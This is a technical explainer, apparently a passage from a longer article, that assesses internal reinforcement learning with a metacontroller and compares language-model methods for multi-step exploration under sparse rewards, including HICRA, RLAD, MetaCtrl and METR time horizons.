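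Choosing the settings took more experience than one training run. For each method, the team tried five learning rates with each version of the metacontroller and picked the combination that did best at reinforcement learning on the test task. For internal RL, the versions included seven values of $\alpha$, giving up to 35 combinations. Someone with a new task would not know which setting works until at least one run had earned rewards. The sudden improvement in prediction might help choose $\alpha$ beforehand, but the team used it only to analyse the method.

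The comparison leaves out some simpler remedies, such as rewarding each correct colour or starting with a shorter route. If the model makes each new transition about 8 percent of the time, it would complete the first two pairs of the grid route in about 2 percent of attempts. A batch of 1,024 attempts would then contain about 20 successes, enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to start. A trainer could then add one pair at a time. The researchers deliberately left out these remedies because they wanted a method that works when nobody can define intermediate progress. Their results show that internal RL can succeed without a curriculum or step-by-step rewards, but not that it works better than those methods would.

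The team also didn't test random changes to the activations that last for a fixed number of steps. Such a test would show how much of the early success comes from persistence alone, and how much from codes that correspond to subgoals. The jointly trained version suggests that persistence isn't enough, since it almost never succeeded even though its codes lasted for whole recordings. But those codes may have lasted too long to produce a new combination.

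Like other skills learned from past behaviour, the codes can only recombine what the frozen model already does. Kobayashi and colleagues mention an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent alternates between learning a model of its experience and using that model's representations to gather new experience. Over repeated rounds, the model could learn from routes the agent found through reinforcement learning, and those routes could become parts of longer ones. The team ran only one round, so it is unknown whether the set of skills would keep growing.

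Independent work has so far given some support to the discovery of subgoals, but the result on sparse rewards still rests on the original experiments. The 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper with the same central claims. An open-source version of the method by a programmer known as lucidrains dates from December 27, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller* entry. The *metacontroller* page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, credits a contributor, Diego Calanzone, with reproducing the division into interpretable segments in BabyAI, a different grid world. The page describes work on the coloured-cell task as ongoing and lists no successful reinforcement learning run.

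Those experiments used models with six or eight layers, trained only on agents walking between coloured cells. The researchers say that the controlled setting calls for caution, and they name reasoning in language models as a promising next test. *INTACT* (2026) found that training a small addition to a frozen language model can work at that scale on mathematics and science questions. However, its encoder learns to stand in for early steps of written reasoning and does not discover when one subgoal ends and the next begins. In the grid and ant tasks, the researchers could check the switches against the true subgoals. A written proof has no record of true subgoals, and its useful steps may not be reusable in arbitrary order.

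## Do multi-step choices help language models that reason in text?

A language model can commit to an approach in a few tokens, for example by opening a proof with "let's use induction". If it samples sixteen responses, it may try several approaches without a controller or learned options. A written plan is already a high-level action, and ordinary token sampling explores plans. This is a strong reason to doubt that language models need a separate way to make multi-step choices.

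If $z$ is a plan the model might write for problem $x$, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,P(\text{success} \mid x, z).$$

A good plan can make several rare decisions likely at once, just as persistent weight noise can. If that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in 800, about one in every 50 GRPO groups of 16 samples will contain a success.

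A written plan doesn't help if the model almost never writes the right one, and treating the plan as a single action doesn't make the right plan more likely. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, treats an agent's whole output as one "macro action", but still calculates its probability by multiplying token probabilities. Sampling more varied plans also doesn't help if the model doesn't follow them, because it is then equally likely to succeed after every plan.

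### Giving planning tokens more credit

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models learn to reason in two overlapping phases. A model first becomes reliable at routine work such as arithmetic and formatting, and then improves mainly by trying a wider range of plans. In the eight language and vision-language models the team tracked, uncertainty on routine tokens typically fell early in training, and then the variety of planning phrases rose along with accuracy and response length. The first phase was short or absent in models that were already competent. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 never reached the second phase, and its accuracy stalled and then fell.

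To find planning phrases, the team took short phrases from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the 20 percent of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They reasoned that a planning phrase recurs across many problems, while a calculation belongs to one. The resulting list includes "let's try a different angle", but also "so", "but" and "now", which often introduce routine steps. Removing 30 percent of the phrases at random barely changed the results, so the results don't depend on a few entries. But this doesn't show that the phrases express plans. Longer responses may also contain more varied phrases simply because they have more room.

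The team's training method, HICRA, changes GRPO's advantage $\hat A$ for every token in a planning phrase to

$$\hat A + 0.2\,|\hat A|.$$

Planning tokens therefore get 20 percent more credit in successful attempts and 20 percent less blame in failed ones. When every attempt in a group fails, $\hat A$ is zero and so is the adjusted advantage. For the Llama model in the table below, so many groups had equal scores that the researchers had to filter those groups out.

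| Starting model | 2024 AIME, GRPO | 2024 AIME, HICRA | 2025 AIME, GRPO | 2025 AIME, HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5% | 73.1% | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3% | 18.8% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

HICRA beat GRPO on nearly all the mathematics benchmarks with the Qwen models, but with Llama it did better on four and worse on two. On Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, another training recipe, scored exactly the same as HICRA on four of the six benchmarks, and each scored higher on one of the other two.

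These gains are better evidence that reweighting tokens helps than that a hierarchy does. The model still samples one token at a time and can depart from a plan it has written. *From Reasoning to Agentic* accordingly classifies HICRA as a credit-assignment method.

The formula also rewards planning phrases just for appearing. If half the attempts in a group succeed and a phrase is equally common in successes and failures, its GRPO advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. HICRA changes them to +0.6 and −0.4, so the phrase becomes more likely even though it made no difference. None of the three main baselines (the untrained model, GRPO, and GRPO with an entropy bonus) gave the same boost to other common phrases, so the experiments can't show whether it matters that the phrases concern planning.

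Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence in models' mistakes. They asked GPT-4o to pick the main cause of each failed attempt from four options, and planning errors fell more during training than other errors did. This suggests that models learn to plan better, but it would also happen if ordinary token-level training were enough to teach them to plan.

HICRA probably makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve. One vision-language model was about as likely to succeed at least once in eight training attempts with HICRA as with GRPO, but its final accuracy was higher with HICRA.

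### Grouping tokens into longer actions

A trainer can also assign credit to runs of several tokens. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did this with PPO, using scores from a model of human preferences for tasks such as summarization and dialogue. The method matched ordinary PPO in roughly half to three-fifths of the training time. With further training, it outperformed ordinary PPO by up to 30 percent on summarization and code generation and 8 percent on question answering.

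Fixed-length runs of tokens worked best, outperforming runs that followed the sentence's grammar. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on finding meaningful units. It more likely comes from having fewer separate choices to assign credit to, as with long-lasting options.

Grouping tokens doesn't affect what the model tries before its first reward, because the policy still samples each token separately. Grouping also offers less benefit to GRPO than to PPO, because GRPO already gives every token in a response the same score. Chai and colleagues point out that their method approaches GRPO as the groups grow to the length of the whole response.

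### Sampling a strategy before the solution

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Knows Another Way* that a model's attempts at a problem tend to follow one dominant strategy, even when the model can use others. When that strategy fails, more samples mostly repeat it. Putting a strategy in the prompt does change what the model samples.

Researchers grouped a model's solutions by its internal activations and looked for strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring out. Five of seven candidates passed: breaking the problem into steps, setting up equations, applying a known formula, working backwards from the answer, and considering how the solution would change if one condition were different.

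For each training problem, their method makes two attempts with each strategy and two without a strategy. It then makes more attempts, averaging ten per problem, where it predicts a mix of successes and failures. The trainer also uses successful guided attempts to update the model on the problem alone, so that the model can later solve it without the instruction.

Those updates need a correction because the instruction makes some solutions much more likely. If a solution is a thousand times less likely without the instruction, an exact correction would multiply its update by one thousandth. The team never lets this factor fall below one half. This makes the update inexact but lets the model learn much faster from solutions it would rarely find without the instruction.

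The team tested trained models on new problems that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. Every method used the same total number of training attempts.

| Training | Previously failed problems solved | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17% | 34.6% |
| Five generic strategies | 19% | 34.9% |
| Five discovered strategies | 26% | 36.9% |

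The generic strategies, such as planning before calculating or looking for a similar problem, helped only a little, so an arbitrary high-level instruction isn't enough. With the discovered strategies, 73 percent of the newly solved problems were first solved by an approach other than the base model's dominant one. This is some of the best evidence that choosing among approaches helps a language model find rewards.

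But a base model that fails a problem sixteen times may still be able to solve it. At a success rate of 2 percent, it would fail all sixteen attempts 72 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues describe the strategies as ones the model already has. Their experiments used Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they don't show what would happen on problems with a one-in-a-million success rate.

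They also found that during ordinary training, some strategy instructions lost their effect before the model had learned to use the strategies unprompted. To prevent this, their method keeps training the model on successful attempts with the instruction still in the prompt.

### Learning to propose hints

Five fixed strategies can't include the particular lemma a problem needs. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write hints for each problem and another to solve the problem using them. For a question about the divisors of 2025, one hint was to represent each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. The hint writer's reward is the solver's average success rate with the hint.

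To stop the solver from ignoring hints, the team included some problems without hints and gave the solver no reward on them. The team started from Qwen3-1.7B and compared the result with training by DAPO, the variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer gets the same score.

| Model | 2025 AIME, no hint | 2025 AIME, with hints | Hard problems, no hint | Hard problems, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
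| Before training | 33.8% | 36.3% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| DAPO | 37.9% | 34.9% | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% | 23.5% | 24.8% |

RLAD with hints scored about 4.5 points higher on the 2025 AIME than DAPO without hints, and about 3 points higher on the hard problems. The same hints lowered the DAPO model's AIME accuracy by 3 points, so a solver may need training to use them.

The team compared many solutions without hints to fewer solutions for each of several hints, keeping the total number of attempts equal. In the largest comparison on the 2025 AIME, RLAD solved 87 percent of problems at least once and DAPO solved 82 percent. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is one or two problems. On 90 visual puzzles, hints raised an untrained 4-billion-parameter solver's chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts from 24.7 to 33.2 percent.

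The hints helped the models solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts, but part of the knowledge came from o4-mini, a stronger model whose hints the hint writer first learned from. In early tests on school-level word problems, only long, detailed hints from o4-mini consistently helped, and only if the solver was good enough to use them.

Qu and colleagues also tried training a single model to both write and use hints, but it quickly lost the ability to write them. Even with two models, the hint writer depends on the solver's successes. If the solver fails with every hint, every hint gets zero reward, so the search for a good hint has no reward to guide it, just like the search for a good solution.

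### Choosing turn by turn

For agents that use tools, a turn is a natural unit longer than a token. In each turn, the agent writes a command or message and the environment responds, so the agent gets new information before its next choice. *Turn-PPO* (2025) calculates one advantage for each turn instead of one for each token. It cites two other projects that found turn-level PPO usually works better than the alternatives they tested, especially on long and complex tasks.

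Assigning credit to a turn doesn't make a good turn easier to sample. *SimpleTIR* (2025) describes each turn as an option, with a high-level process that chooses turns and a low-level process that writes them. But it trains one policy that samples every token, and the low-level process has no reward of its own.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves computation by letting several attempts share their early turns. If four ten-turn attempts share their first five turns, the agent generates 25 turns instead of 40. The method outperformed independent attempts with less sampling. It helps most when the shared turns are good, because an unrecoverable mistake in them makes all four attempts fail.

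*HiPER* (2026) comes closer to the classical theory of options. The agent chooses a subgoal, keeps it for several turns, and picks each action based on it. This can prevent the agent from abandoning a good plan. But the agent still has to come up with the right subgoal, and if it almost never does, it is unlikely to find the first reward.

### Actions without words

A language model's multi-step actions can be internal rather than written as text. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Tang and Wu (2026) learn a small set of internal actions from recorded agent attempts, each standing for several steps of behaviour. Their agents needed far fewer action tokens and less time, and succeeded as often or more often. The method mainly makes familiar behaviour more efficient, and like other skills learned from recordings, its actions may leave out a step that a new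 task needs.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons partly in internal vectors instead of words. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this training gave higher accuracy with fewer vectors than methods that only imitate written reasoning. The comparison supports using reinforcement learning in this setting, but it doesn't test whether exploring with internal vectors finds rewards that sampling words would miss.

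*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) is closer to internal RL, where a controller chooses codes that steer a frozen model towards subgoals. It looks for an internal variable that corresponds to the model's strategy, using artificial problems that can be solved in several valid ways. The paper suggests that such a variable could guide exploration better than token sampling alone, but it doesn't train a model that way.

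### A controller for a frozen model

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate controller that steers a frozen reasoning model through text. At the end of a paragraph, the 4-billion-parameter controller either lets the model continue or tells it to reason more concisely, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. GRPO trains the controller with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus up to 0.5 for brevity, and −1 for a wrong answer.

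| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the set of benchmarks differs slightly between the two model families. Wen and colleagues trained the controller only with the 7-billion-parameter model, but its choices transfer well to other models, although with the 32-billion-parameter model it saved tokens without improving accuracy.

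The four actions contain no information about how to solve the problem, so they can't supply a lemma that the model would never generate, although they can keep it from abandoning a correct answer. If every attempt fails, every reward is −1 and the controller also has nothing to learn from.

A small set of high-level actions can also lower accuracy when the controller chooses badly. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50 percent alone and 56.7 percent with the trained controller. With each of four larger general-purpose models as the controller, without special training, it scored between 30 and 36.7 percent. Some of them cut the reasoning short too often on difficult problems. The trained controller mostly let the model continue reasoning, and did so 77 percent of the time on the hardest problems in MATH500.

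### Long software tasks

Meanwhile, models trained largely by sampling tokens can now do very long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks the model completes in half of its attempts. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and it has since grown to many hours.

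AI companies don't disclose all their training methods, but Yang and colleagues write that PPO and GRPO dominate current practice, and both usually explore by sampling tokens. These results would be very hard to explain if models needed a separate mechanism for multi-step choices to complete long tasks. Suppose a task at a model's time horizon, which the model finishes half the time, has 1,000 steps that matter. The chance of an unrepaired error at each step can then be only about 0.07 percent on average. Token-level training, together with pretraining and whatever else the developers used, has evidently produced models that reliable.

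A time horizon measures what a model can do after training, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeded when training began. The developers may have started with shorter tasks, shown the model worked solutions, or rewarded partial progress. A model writing software can also get feedback along the way by running its program and reading the error message. An agent that writes a plan and follows it is already making multi-step choices in text.

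Token-level training could also have reached long tasks gradually, without ever having to learn from a near-zero success rate. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of success halves with each additional time horizon:

| Task length, in time horizons | Human time, if the horizon is 10 hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 40 hours | 1 in 16 |
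| 10 | 100 hours | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 200 hours | about 1 in a million |

Real tasks won't follow this pattern exactly, but it suggests that a model can average one success per group of sixteen attempts on tasks four times as long as its horizon. Training on those tasks could extend the horizon and let the model sometimes succeed at even longer ones, much as a curriculum does.

This approach doesn't work when even the shortest useful version of a task requires a decision that the model almost never makes. Kobayashi and colleagues' model succeeded about once in a million attempts on the grid task, even though the task lasts at most 100 moves. It was hard because pretraining had made the required changes of direction unlikely. A model's performance on long software tasks can't show how it would learn to make those changes.
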